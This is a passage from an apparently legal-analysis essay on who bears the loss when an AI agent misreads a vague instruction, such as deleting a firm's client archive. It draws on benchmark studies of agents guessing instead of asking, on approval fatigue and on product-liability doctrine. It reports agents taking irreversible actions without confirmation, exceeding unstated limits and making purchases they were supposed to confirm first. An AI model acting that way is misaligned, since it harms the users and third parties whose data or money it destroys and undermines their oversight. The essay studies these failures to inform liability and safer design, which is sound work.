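Juries also seem to adjust the percentage to get the result they want. *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes* (Best and Donohue, 2012) examined 823 jury findings from American negligence trials in 2001 and 2005. In states with the pure rule, juries put more than half the fault on the claimant in 21.9% of cases. In states where that finding would have eliminated the award, they did so in only 7.5% of cases, and more often chose exactly half or a little less. Differences between the cases that reach trial could explain some of the gap, but most of these juries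 knew about the cut-off, and the findings in the two groups of states differed mainly near it.

A jury that thinks the owner is 55% at fault may therefore write down 50%. The owner would then receive $20,000, $2,000 more than under the supposedly more generous pure rule. Best and Donohue call the percentage "highly subjective" and hard to contradict with objective facts.

A developer with thousands of claims can absorb this variation, since high and low shares average out, but the owner of the archive has only one trial. Yao's standard should narrow the range in extreme cases, where the developer built no confirmation step or the user knowingly disabled one, because the jury could easily see who was at fault. The archive case falls between these extremes, as most misreadings probably will. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet compared the framework with actual court decisions.

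### Hindsight

A jury reads the instruction already knowing that the archive was lost. That knowledge partly explains why "old client files" seems an absurdly careless thing to say to a machine that can delete, and why the agent's failure to realise that the owner meant duplicates seems just as absurd. Gabison and Xian note that anticipating every possible scenario in an instruction would be impossibly costly. Every instruction therefore has gaps, and the jury knows which one mattered because the loss has already happened.

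The log offers some protection against hindsight because it records what the agent had seen before the deletion. If the agent had listed a laptop folder called "client duplicates" alongside the archive, it could have noticed the second meaning. If it had seen only the archive, the owner's meaning was much less obvious at the time than it looks in court. Rerunning the instruction is a less reliable check, since Gabison and Xian report that agents can behave differently on repeated trials of the same prompt.

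### Who holds the log

The developer often controls this evidence and has the most to lose from it. In the Tesla case, for example, the company repeatedly denied having certain data from the crash until a forensic expert hired by the claimants found it, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million in Autopilot crash*. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. The trade site Electrek, in *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), reads the trial transcripts far less charitably. The case was worth millions, and the claimants got the data because they could afford an expert.

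Yao replies that a missing or self-serving log should count against whoever controlled the logging. A court could treat the gap as evidence of a defective design, draw an adverse inference (assume the lost record was unfavourable to the party that lost it) or shift the burden of proof to that party.

Federal procedure gives this only limited support. Since December 2015, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has allowed an adverse inference for lost electronic records only when a party intended to deprive its opponent of them. Several federal appeals courts had previously accepted negligence as enough, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal Judicature. The rule also covers only records that a party should have kept because of a lawsuit, as a federal court in Arizona explained in *Fast v. GoDaddy.com LLC* (2022). A developer that routinely deletes its logs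 after 30 days, before anyone could expect a claim, is therefore unlikely to be penalized under it. The rule also doesn't apply if the agent never recorded its steps, because no records were lost.

Judges have milder remedies when the developer lost the record only through carelessness but the other side was harmed. They can let the jury hear about the missing record, or stop the developer from introducing evidence on the point. The duty to preserve evidence begins once litigation is reasonably foreseeable, so the owner can improve the odds by writing to the developer on the day of the deletion to threaten a claim and ask it to keep the log.

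Treating poor logging as a design defect avoids the question of intent, but the lack of a log did not cause the archive's deletion. Poor logging is a better reason to make the developer disprove fault. American courts or legislatures would have to adopt that rule for agents, whereas the EU's new product liability rules already include disclosure duties.

### Claims too small for an inquiry

Working out each party's share of the fault takes lawyers, a readable log and perhaps an expert. That may be worth it when $24,000 is at stake, but probably not for a small loss. If a court found Geoffrey Fowler 40% at fault for the $31.43 grocery order, for example, he would win $18.86.

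Yao concedes that strict liability, compulsory insurance or a no-fault fund may compensate victims better when the liable party cannot pay. Small claims also need a simpler approach. Gabison and Xian suggest that providers and users divide liability by contract, once legislators and courts have clarified each side's rights. For example, a developer could promise to refund any purchase under $100 that its agent made without confirmation, so nobody would need to argue about percentages of fault. Such a promise would not help the design firm's client, which has no contract with the developer.

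## Whether agents can notice ambiguity and ask at an acceptable cost

The design defect argument assumes that the agent could have asked first. A developer can easily make an agent ask before a permanent deletion, but with a routine message, such as the one about the late launch, the agent has to notice the second meaning by itself. If nobody can build an agent that does this in a way users would tolerate, the claimant in such a case has no reasonable alternative design to offer.

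Researchers have tested this since 2025 by taking tasks with complete instructions, removing some details or making them vague, and recording whether the agent asks or guesses. In many of these tests, a second AI model is given the missing details and plays the user.

### Guessing instead of asking

Left to themselves, most agents guess what an ambiguous instruction means. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 500 reports of real software faults, some complete and some cut down to a vague summary. The researchers told the models they could ask if anything was unclear. Four of the six failed to ask about more than half of the vague reports, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44%.

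Those models are old now, but newer ones also guess. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on clear and ambiguous versions of 112 data-analysis tasks. In 51 of the tasks, the ambiguous version left unclear which of two table columns the agent should learn to predict. The agents chose the wrong column in 39% to 63% of these, about what tossing a coin would produce, and never mentioned that there had been a choice.

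*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to everyday errands. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, attempted 74 web tasks, such as ordering food, sending an email or gathering information, in 3,330 runs. Another model played 44 invented people, rephrased the requests as each person might put them, and answered up to five questions per run. On the information tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, and the other seven models in 5% or fewer. Across all the tasks, the agents met 69% of the requirements with the original wording and 44% with the rephrased requests.

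A high success rate is weak evidence that a developer's agent resolves ambiguity, because the agent may have guessed. *EgoUseBench* (2026) includes 28 tasks in which an agent must pick an item on a website from an unclear request. The paper reviewed 78 runs in which one of four models picked the right item. In 69 of them, the agent chose while at least two items still fitted what it knew. It had received an answer that settled the choice in only three runs.

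### What prompts a question

A careful assistant asks more readily when a mistake would do more harm, but *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found almost no sign of this in agents. The study used 69 routine jobs in running software systems, such as deleting old branches of code, with 32 versions of the instruction for each, 2,208 in all. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they named its object, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared system. Five combinations of model and agent software ran these instructions with confirmations switched off. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would spread and nobody could undo it.

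Naming the object made a much larger difference. In runs where the agents acted, they did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time when the instruction gave the object's full name, but only 8.6% of the time when it used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one". "Old client files" is the same kind of phrase. The agents asked more often as the object became vaguer, and Ji and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent can see the candidates and ask which one the user means. Across the five combinations, agents asked in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs.

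Agents seldom ask about limits that users leave unclear. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four agent programs on 48 computer tasks, for 20,160 runs. When the researchers removed the rules about what the agent could touch, the agents finished as many tasks as before but kept to the missing rules in only 4.7% of runs, compared with 98.7% when they knew the rules. Nobody can fairly blame an agent for breaking a rule it never received, but it could have asked. The researchers estimate that answering the few questions the agents did ask would have raised compliance only to 9.4%. If a user forgets to mention a folder, narrow permissions would protect it much better than waiting for the agent to ask.

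An agent may also discover an ambiguity only after it has started work. The design firm's agent could not know that the laptop held duplicates until it looked there. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps, ambiguities or contradictions. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of these problems when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had only the instruction. Questions asked before the work begins would therefore miss most of the problems.

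Many of these tests leave out a detail, but misreadings often begin with wording that seems sufficient. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, while an obvious omission could alert them that something was missing. Agents may therefore catch fewer misreadings than tests with missing details suggest.

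### Needless questions

An agent that asked about everything would rarely misread anybody, but few people would keep using it. In the test by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B came close to asking about everything when strongly encouraged to ask, and sought clarification on 94% of the vague reports and 93% of the complete ones. With the same encouragement, Claude Sonnet 4 sought clarification on 82% of the vague reports and only 3% of the complete ones.

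Gemini 3.1 Pro did better still on one of the two task sets that Stoisser and colleagues used, asking questions about 94% of the ambiguous tasks and none of the clear ones. On the other set, most models hardly asked, and the researchers conclude that agents cannot reliably tell when to ask.

Agents also ask many unhelpful questions. Li and colleagues found that 24% of the 609 questions agents asked in their study were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said. In tests by Trinh and colleagues, between 26% and 57% of a model's questions addressed a real problem, depending on the model.

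Developers can change how often an agent asks questions, sometimes by adding a sentence or two to its standing instructions. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one set of 300 runs that the user was waiting to answer, and in another that the user was very busy. It asked 266 questions in the first set and 124 in the second. Being able to ask raised its average score by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 points with the busy one. With strong encouragement to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 let 18% of vague reports pass without a question, down from 44%, and didn't ask more needless questions. But similar encouragement made Deepseek-v2 ask less, and the share it let pass rose from 31% to 94%. A claimant who proposes such an instruction as the safer design would have to test it on the model in question.

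Training can also help. After Trinh and colleagues rewarded a fairly small model for asking relevant questions, it asked better ones and completed more tasks, including in a field it had not been trained in. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a trained agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague requests and decided correctly whether to ask in about 84% of cases. Courts normally consider what was feasible when the developer sold the product, so these results are more relevant to agents sold from now on than to the one that bought Geoffrey Fowler's eggs in early 2025.

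### How much an answer helps

Agents that get answers recover much of the performance they lose when details are missing. Pu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks involving various online tools, counting a task as solved if one of three attempts succeeded. The model solved all of the original tasks, 47% of the incomplete versions without asking, and 78% when it could ask. Vijayvargiya and colleagues made their agents ask and report improvements of up to 74% over agents that did not.

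The gains were much smaller on office work. On 85 incomplete tasks in a simulated company, the five models Pu and colleagues tested gained 4 to 7 percentage points from being able to ask. Asking more often did not always help. On the online tools, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, but both gained 32 points.

Li and colleagues also required GPT-6 Astra to ask a question, but this was not enough to recover what it had lost on the rephrased requests. In about 60% of the runs that lost points across the nine models, the agent had worked on what the user asked for and still got it wrong, which a question cannot prevent. The owner of the design firm would therefore have to show that an answer would have changed what the agent did. This should be easy with the archive, since "only the duplicates" is hard to get wrong.

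### Agents in ordinary use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026, is the fullest published account of how often a deployed AI agent stops to ask for clarification. In 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

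Anthropic found that Claude stopped to offer the user a choice of approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and to seek approval in 11%. New users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In some of these cases, the agent probably should have asked.

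These figures show that people will use a product that asks questions, but they don't show whether it asks the right ones. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The figures also depend on how Claude itself categorized the sessions, and programmers may tolerate questions that would annoy someone ordering groceries.

### What products do before a risky action

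By default, Claude Code needs the user's permission each time it runs a command, edits a file or reads a file outside the folder it started in, according to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry. Coding agents usually delete files and publish code by running commands, so the default covers both. Users can turn it off. Anthropic reports that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users who have completed 750 sessions do so in more than 40%.

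AARP reports that OpenAI promised ChatGPT's agent mode would check with the user before any step with "real-world consequences", such as a purchase or an email. The company also trained it to refuse bank transfers. Read literally, the promise also covers deleting an archive or publishing an article. The software vendor Spur reports that ChatGPT Work replaced agent mode in July 2026 and asks before bookings or payments.

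OpenAI promised less about ambiguity. Its help page said that agent mode would pause for clarification or confirmation "when needed", which left the decision to the model. OpenAI also advised users to avoid open-ended prompts such as "Check my email and handle everything". This advice helps a claimant because it shows that OpenAI foresaw such prompts, but OpenAI will cite it as a warning to users.

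How the agent presents a request for approval also matters. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that connects a model to its tools, points out that the model usually writes the description the user sees, so "a dangerous command can carry a calm reason". It recommends that this software show its own warning first. A preview saying "tidying client folders" would have done little to warn the design firm's owner, but "permanently deletes 212 finished projects" might have stopped the owner from approving.

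### What the evidence can show a court

Experiments like these can show that a safer design is technically possible. In a 2025 test, Claude Sonnet 4 asked about 82% of vague instructions and 3% of clear ones, so a developer would find it hard to claim that no agent can tell them apart. But the vague instructions in that test were missing so much detail that they were easier to spot than one like "tell the team".

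Experiments provide much less evidence about how much questions burden users in ordinary use. The model simulating the user answers immediately, shows no annoyance at the interruption and always retains the user's goal. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with real people and found that simulated users overestimate agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimate it on hard ones.

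A rival product's default is stronger evidence, because another company has built the design, sold it and kept its customers. The developer of a coding agent that deletes files without approval would have to explain why its agent could not ask first, as Claude Code does. It would probably reply that many experienced users switch approvals off, which suggests that they find them a burden. The claimant can answer that the owner of the design firm was never given that choice. The comparison is weaker for an office agent, which serves different people and sends far more messages. A published default also shows only what the developer intended. Operator, for example, bought the eggs without asking, although it was supposed to ask first.

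When one company built the model and another built the agent around it, experiments can also help a court decide whose design to examine. Ji and colleagues found that the same OpenAI model asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's own agent software and in 10.5% inside another program, though they still attribute the tendency to ask mainly to the model. Huang and colleagues found more variation between agent programs than between models, but most of it came from one program that asked in 26.6% of runs. The other three averaged between 8.5% and 10.7%. A claimant could reasonably sue both companies on this evidence. The best proof would be to run the owner's instruction many times on the defendant's own agent, with and without the proposed change.

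### Replacing the invented figures

The earlier cost-benefit calculation assumed that one deletion instruction in 10,000 ends in a disaster costing $60,000, and that an over-cautious agent makes forty checks per instruction at $0.25 each. Published data suggest that an agent could make far fewer checks. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents running on its models, Anthropic judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. An agent that takes forty actions per instruction and checks only the irreversible ones would make about one check for every three instructions, at a cost of $0.08 per instruction instead of $10. An office agent would need more checks, however, because the sample leans heavily towards software work and Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible.

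For routine messages, the important unknown is how many instructions have a second meaning that matters. In tests, researchers choose this share themselves. For example, half of the requests in a shopping test in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) were missing details such as colour or material. Real instructions are probably clear much more often, in which case even a discerning agent asks mostly needless questions.

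Suppose one office instruction in 100 has a second meaning that matters, and an agent asks as accurately as Claude Sonnet 4 did at its best. Out of 10,000 instructions, it would ask about 82 of the 100 ambiguous ones and 297 of the 9,900 clear ones. Almost four in five questions would be unnecessary, but at $0.25 each, all 379 would cost about $95, or $1.16 for each ambiguity caught. If the agent would have guessed right half the time without asking, each misreading avoided costs $2.31. That is worth paying even to avoid sending a message to the wrong department. An agent that asked as indiscriminately as Llama 3.1 70B would spend about $25 per ambiguity caught, which is worth paying to save an archive but not to avoid a confusing email.

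A question may cost far more than $0.25, though. The user has to stop other work, remember the task and answer, and the agent may sit idle until then. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* reports that four of the five systems it tested wait for approval without any time limit. If Sebastian Heyneman's agent had asked about the sponsorship while he slept, it might have done nothing until morning. At $5 per question, the more accurate agent's questions would cost about $23 per ambiguity caught. Researchers also have to assume how much a question burdens the user. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) describes a shopping test in which a refused purchase uses up twice as much of the simulated shopper's patience as a question does. That ratio might suit a small purchase but not a 24,000-franc sponsorship.

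Developers could supply most of the missing figures from their own records. These would show reversed deletions, complaints, the delay between an agent's question and the user's answer, and the share of users who switch questions off because they find the delay too long. The delay is a rough measure of the burden of asking.

A trial inside a working product would come closest to settling the question. The developer would randomly assign users to two versions of the agent, one that asks when it detects a second meaning and one that does not. Over several months, it would compare how many actions users reversed, how much they lost, how long they spent answering questions and how many turned the questions off. Software companies often compare versions of their products this way, so if a developer claims that questions are too burdensome, a court could fairly ask whether it has run such a trial.

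## Whether a warning or a vague instruction shifts the loss to the user

A developer whose agent failed to ask when it could have may still try to shift the loss to the user. It can argue that the owner of the design firm went ahead despite a warning that the agent might delete the wrong files, or that giving an instruction as vague as "clear out the old client files" was a misuse of the product. Neither argument justifies leaving the client with its $20,000 loss, because the client received no warning and gave no instruction. Both are relevant to who bears the owner's $40,000 loss and how the developer and the owner split the client's loss.

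### When a developer has to warn

The Restatement's duty to warn covers only foreseeable risks, meaning those the developer knew about or could have discovered when it supplied the agent. Misreadings are now clearly foreseeable. Section 10 also requires a seller to warn about a danger it discovers after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so, which depends partly on whether the seller can reach its customers. While a kettle maker seldom knows who owns its kettles, an agent's developer can show every user an on-screen message within a day.

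To be adequate, a warning must describe the danger and how serious it is in terms the expected users will understand, and they must be likely to notice it. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), a law firm's advice to AI companies, points out that claims about warnings often depend on how visible the warning is, when it appears and how often it is repeated. A sentence in the terms of service may therefore give the developer little protection. The firm suggests warning users when the risk is higher and again during long sessions.

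Nobody has to warn about an obvious danger, such as the sharpness of a knife. A developer will say, correctly, that everyone knows AI makes mistakes, but whether the danger was obvious depends on how one describes it. Although most people know that an agent may misunderstand them, far fewer would expect it to permanently erase a shared archive based on a guess. Arnold & Porter expects defendants to argue that a risk was obvious especially when the user was sophisticated or had used the system many times. The engineers at PocketOS would therefore find this argument harder to answer than the design firm would.

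The obviousness of a danger defeats a claim for failure to warn, but does not by itself defeat a claim that the design was defective. The Restatement treats obviousness as one factor in judging a design, so a saw may need a guard even though anyone can see the blade.

A warning has a similar limit. The Restatement's commentary on design defects says that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". A maker that can reasonably remove a danger must do so, rather than leave a significant part of it in place and warn about it. The Texas Supreme Court applied this rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A label on a tyre warned mechanics never to mount it on a rim half an inch too large, and showed a man thrown into the air by an exploding tyre. Roger Martinez mounted it on such a rim, and it exploded. The court upheld his compensation because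 the maker could have used a safer bead, the part of the tyre that grips the rim, as some competitors already did.

For the archive, this means a notice cannot excuse the developer's failure to include a ten-cent holding folder. Warnings matter more when no one can propose a good alternative design. For example, a court may decide that an agent cannot reasonably ask before sending every office message, and a warning might then be the most the law can require of the developer.

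Herbosch would hold users responsible for risks they understand, but concedes that many AI systems are too complex for a warning to convey their risks fully.

### A general notice and a specific one

The owner might have seen a notice that read "the agent may make mistakes" or one that read "this will delete 4,112 files from the shared archive".

The general notice applies to everything the agent does, so the owner would have to check every step to follow it, and there would be little point in having an agent. The specific notice gives a number and a place, and the owner can see that both are wrong without knowing anything about AI. It also appears while the owner can still stop the deletion. For a routine message, "send this to 214 people" would let the owner catch a mistake in the same way.

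Under *Uniroyal Goodrich*, even a vivid, specific label may not be enough to shift the loss to the user. Unlike a tyre label, however, software can warn the user just before a mistake, by calculating the effect of a particular deletion and waiting for the user's approval. Such a warning is a confirmation step, and so part of the agent's design. A developer that has built one has done much of what the design defect argument requires.

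The approval prompts that coding agents show users are often less helpful than either notice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble between agents and people's files, and found that these prompts show the command the agent is about to run but not its effect on the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to the trouble in 31 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts.

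*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends that prompts also show whether the user can recover from the action. "Permanently delete" deserves more attention than "move to a folder for 30 days", and a prompt that presents them the same way wastes the user's attention on the harmless one.

### Whether people read what they approve

The largest published set of figures is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone proves little, because most of the commands are probably safe and a careful reader would approve them too.

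A controlled experiment in the same article is more informative. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the owner of an archive. Anthropic also published the results to justify changing its product so that an automated check reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the testers missed commands that were plainly dangerous. A misreading may be harder to catch, because the agent's request to delete client files resembles what the user asked for.

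People did better when the prompts described consequences in plain language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people who did not work in software and had them supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The day contained 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Each prompt named the data, recipient or amount involved. The 34 people who had to approve every action accepted 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of the excessive ones. These are some of the excessive actions they approved:

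| Action nobody had asked for | Approved by |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% |

22 of the 34 refused the permanent deletion. They averaged about eight seconds per decision, roughly half the 15 seconds the earlier calculation allowed for reading a preview.

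Clearer prompts may not explain the whole difference between the two experiments. Yan's participants saw 18 prompts, not dozens, and more than a third of the actions were excessive, so they had reason to stay alert. Fewer prompts don't guarantee more care, either. Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts each. Of the 29 people in that group who had asked the agent to check with them before deleting anything, 17 approved the deletion.

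General knowledge of the danger seems less effective than a specific prompt at making users careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review.

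Developers who inspected diffs, which list the changes in a file line by line, were less likely to approve destructive commands without scrutiny. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, as "4,112 files" does. The developers reported their own behavior, though, and a survey cannot show that inspecting diffs makes people more cautious.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) is further evidence that a label can change what people think of a system without changing what they do. It concerns chatbots that take the user's side in discussions of personal problems, a very different setting from an agent deleting files.

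Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount signs that it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

Expertise makes people less likely to be misled by a wrong AI suggestion, but does not fully protect them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists got only 19.8% of their ratings right, down from 79.7%, while very experienced radiologists got 45.5% right, down from 82.3%.

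People may also believe they have checked when they haven't. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants overseeing agents ran tests and inspected results but often missed the evidence that would have exposed a hidden fault. Their success at finding faults varied a great deal between tasks, but their confidence hardly changed. The owner of the design firm might therefore sincerely testify that they reviewed a preview.

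### How this evidence affects the warning argument

Users' inattention weakens the developer's claim that a notice made the agent safe, and developers can hardly say it surprised them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity have both named approval fatigue, the habit of accepting prompts without reading them, as a core vulnerability. A company that knows this must expect that, after dozens of prompts, another one will protect almost nobody.

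The same evidence can hurt the owner, because someone who sues over a missing warning has to show that an adequate one would probably have prevented the loss. Courts in many states presume that the user would have read and followed it, but the developer can rebut this, for instance with records showing that the owner approved each of the previous 300 prompts within a second. If only 13.6% of people stop a dangerous command, a claimant who relies on that kind of prompt will probably fail. A claimant who proposes a plain description of the deletion may succeed if 22 of 34 people stop when they see one. The owner should therefore propose the specific notice as the missing safeguard, along with the holding folder, which works even if nobody reads the notice.

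A specific preview still looks worthwhile using the earlier invented figures of a $6 expected loss per deletion instruction and a $0.25 cost per preview. If 65% of users stopped the mistake, as in Yan's study, the preview would save $3.90. At the testers' average rate it would save about $0.82, and after 50 prompts only $0.30. A preview shown only before large deletions is therefore much easier to justify than one shown after many other prompts.

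Anthropic drew a different conclusion from its figures. In August 2026 it made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, which previously asked the user before each command. Claimants can no longer cite the old default as proof that customers accept constant approvals, but they can now cite another alternative design, one that does not depend on a tired user. Anthropic also reports that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. A model graded these sessions, and they were not a random sample. It is also uncertain how often such a check would stop a misreading, since deleting the archive is one of the actions the owner's words allowed.

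One large plan may hold people's attention better than many small requests. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. Some users probably reject a plan because they want a different approach, not because they noticed a danger. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a system in which engineers approved 82% of plans, along with research suggesting that a plausible plan can increase misplaced trust.

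An experiment could settle much of this argument. The developer would show some users no notice, others the general notice and others the specific one before the same mistaken deletion. It would run the test both early and late in a working day and count how many users in each group stopped the deletion. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) is a useful model. It assigned 80 volunteers to four approval screens and had each make 12 decisions. Two of the screens contained the same facts and differed only in how they organised them, so the design can separate the effect of having information from the effect of presenting it well. A test for a court should use the defendant's own agent, include mostly harmless requests, and give participants something of their own to lose.

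### The Munich ruling on checking for yourself

A German court has considered the argument that users know not to trust AI. When people searched Google for a Munich publisher together with the German word for "scam", the AI summary above the results answered yes and described the firm as known for dubious practices. The summary had confused the publisher with unrelated companies, a connection that none of the linked pages made.

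In the case decided on 28 May, LG München I (2026), Google argued that sensible users can follow the links and know not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The court replied that someone who makes a statement does not normally escape liability because others could disprove it with further research. The summary was complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to open every link.

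That last point applies well to agents, because developers sell them as a way to hand over work, and a duty to check every step would leave users doing most of that work themselves. The tribunal in the Air Canada case similarly found that a customer did not have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

In other respects the ruling is some distance from a deleted archive:

- It protects a third party's reputation. The publisher had not used the summary, so its position resembles the client's more than the owner's.
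- It is an interim injunction, as Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, notes. The court ordered Google to stop making the claims and awarded no damages. German law does not require fault for such an order.
- It depends on treating the summary as Google's own statement. An agent's email to a customer might fit that description, but deleting a folder is not a statement.
- Google both built the system and offered it to the public, so the court did not have to choose between a developer and a deployer.

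*Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that Google planned to appeal. The law firm SKW Schwarz compares the judgment with another German decision that took a different approach, and treats the two as initial guidance. The court remarked that the summary contained no hint of unreliability, so a developer that gives a clear warning at the right moment might be treated differently.

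Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, would apply the principle to agents. He cites Visa's partnership with OpenAI to build agents that shop for people, and asks whether Visa will take responsibility for a purchase the customer doesn't want. If not, he sees no reason for anyone to trust the system. This is a good argument about what companies should promise customers, but an injunction over a false statement does not require Visa to refund anyone.

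### When misuse defeats a claim

A kitchen chair is for sitting on, but its maker should expect people to stand on it to change a light bulb. Lawyers call this foreseeable misuse, and the maker has to design or warn for it. What the user did can affect a claim in different ways:

- It does not count if the maker should have expected it and the user took ordinary care. The person on the chair recovers in full if a weak leg gives way.
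- It reduces the award if the maker should have expected it but the user was careless, for instance by standing on a chair that was already wobbling. The court then compares the two sides' fault.
- It defeats the claim if the maker had no reason to expect it, or if it was the only cause of the harm. Someone who rides the chair down a ski slope cannot blame its legs.

Some states make misuse a complete defence in circumstances where others would only reduce the award. Under the Restatement, a buyer generally has no reason to suspect that a new product is defective, so failing to discover the defect is not careless unless something should have put the buyer on guard. An owner who assumed that the agent would ask before erasing an archive can fairly argue under this rule that the assumption was not careless.

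How a maker markets a product also affects which uses it should expect. In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), a driver who had been drinking drove a Mercury Cougar at over 100 miles an hour, and the tread came off a tyre that was not built for speeds above 85. A federal appeals court held that Ford should have expected such driving because it had marketed the car for its performance and its appeal to young drivers. The owner's manual mentioned high-speed tyres, but the court found this inadequate because the manual did not indicate whether the car had them.

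### Whether loose wording is misuse

A developer can argue that an agent, like any tool, comes with instructions for use. OpenAI advised users of its agent mode to avoid open-ended prompts. Tests by Ji and colleagues showed that naming things properly also works as a precaution. The owner could have named the folder in the instruction, and only the owner knew which folder was meant.

The owner can argue from *LeBouef* that a developer who sells an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language cannot then treat ordinary language as misuse, just as Ford could not sell speed and then claim to be surprised by speeding. People seldom notice what they have left out of an instruction, because they have only one meaning in mind. The owner who wrote "old client files" was thinking only of duplicates.

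Professionals have the same trouble. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of software developers said that a reason they step in is that the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction. When an instruction is ambiguous, 57% want the agent to pause. If people who write precise instructions for a living expect to be misunderstood, the agent's developer should expect the agent to misunderstand other users too.

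Opening the archive to the agent does not mean the owner authorised everything the agent could do there, though the developer may point to that access. *Let the Agent Do It?* observes that agents can stay within their permissions and still go beyond what the user intended.

The owner has the stronger argument. Loose wording is the normal way to use such a product, and calling it misuse would leave developers responsible only for customers who write precise instructions. Loose wording can still be careless. Someone who types "cancel the Smith order" with two Smith orders open on the desk knows the instruction could mean either one, and a court could fairly reduce that person's award. The published advice against open-ended prompts might also count against a user who had read it, though it is as general as "the agent may make mistakes".

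### Four cases in order

Here are four ways the archive could be lost, ordered from the weakest case for shifting the loss to the owner to the strongest.

Suppose the owner types "clear out the old client files" and the agent deletes the archive without asking. Such loose phrasing is foreseeable use, so it should not defeat the owner's claim, and it should reduce the award only modestly, if at all.

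**An ignored question.** The agent asks whether the owner means the duplicates or the archive. The owner is at lunch, and after ten minutes the agent goes ahead. The owner could have watched the screen, but the developer chose to have the agent treat silence as permission, a choice that would be hard to justify because most agents wait for an answer. The owner has a weaker case after reading the question and typing "just get on with it". The owner then knows that the instruction has two meanings and has refused to choose, which is worse than anything the owner does in the next case. The savings association in *Smith* lost partly because it had ignored its agent's letters about what he planned to pay.

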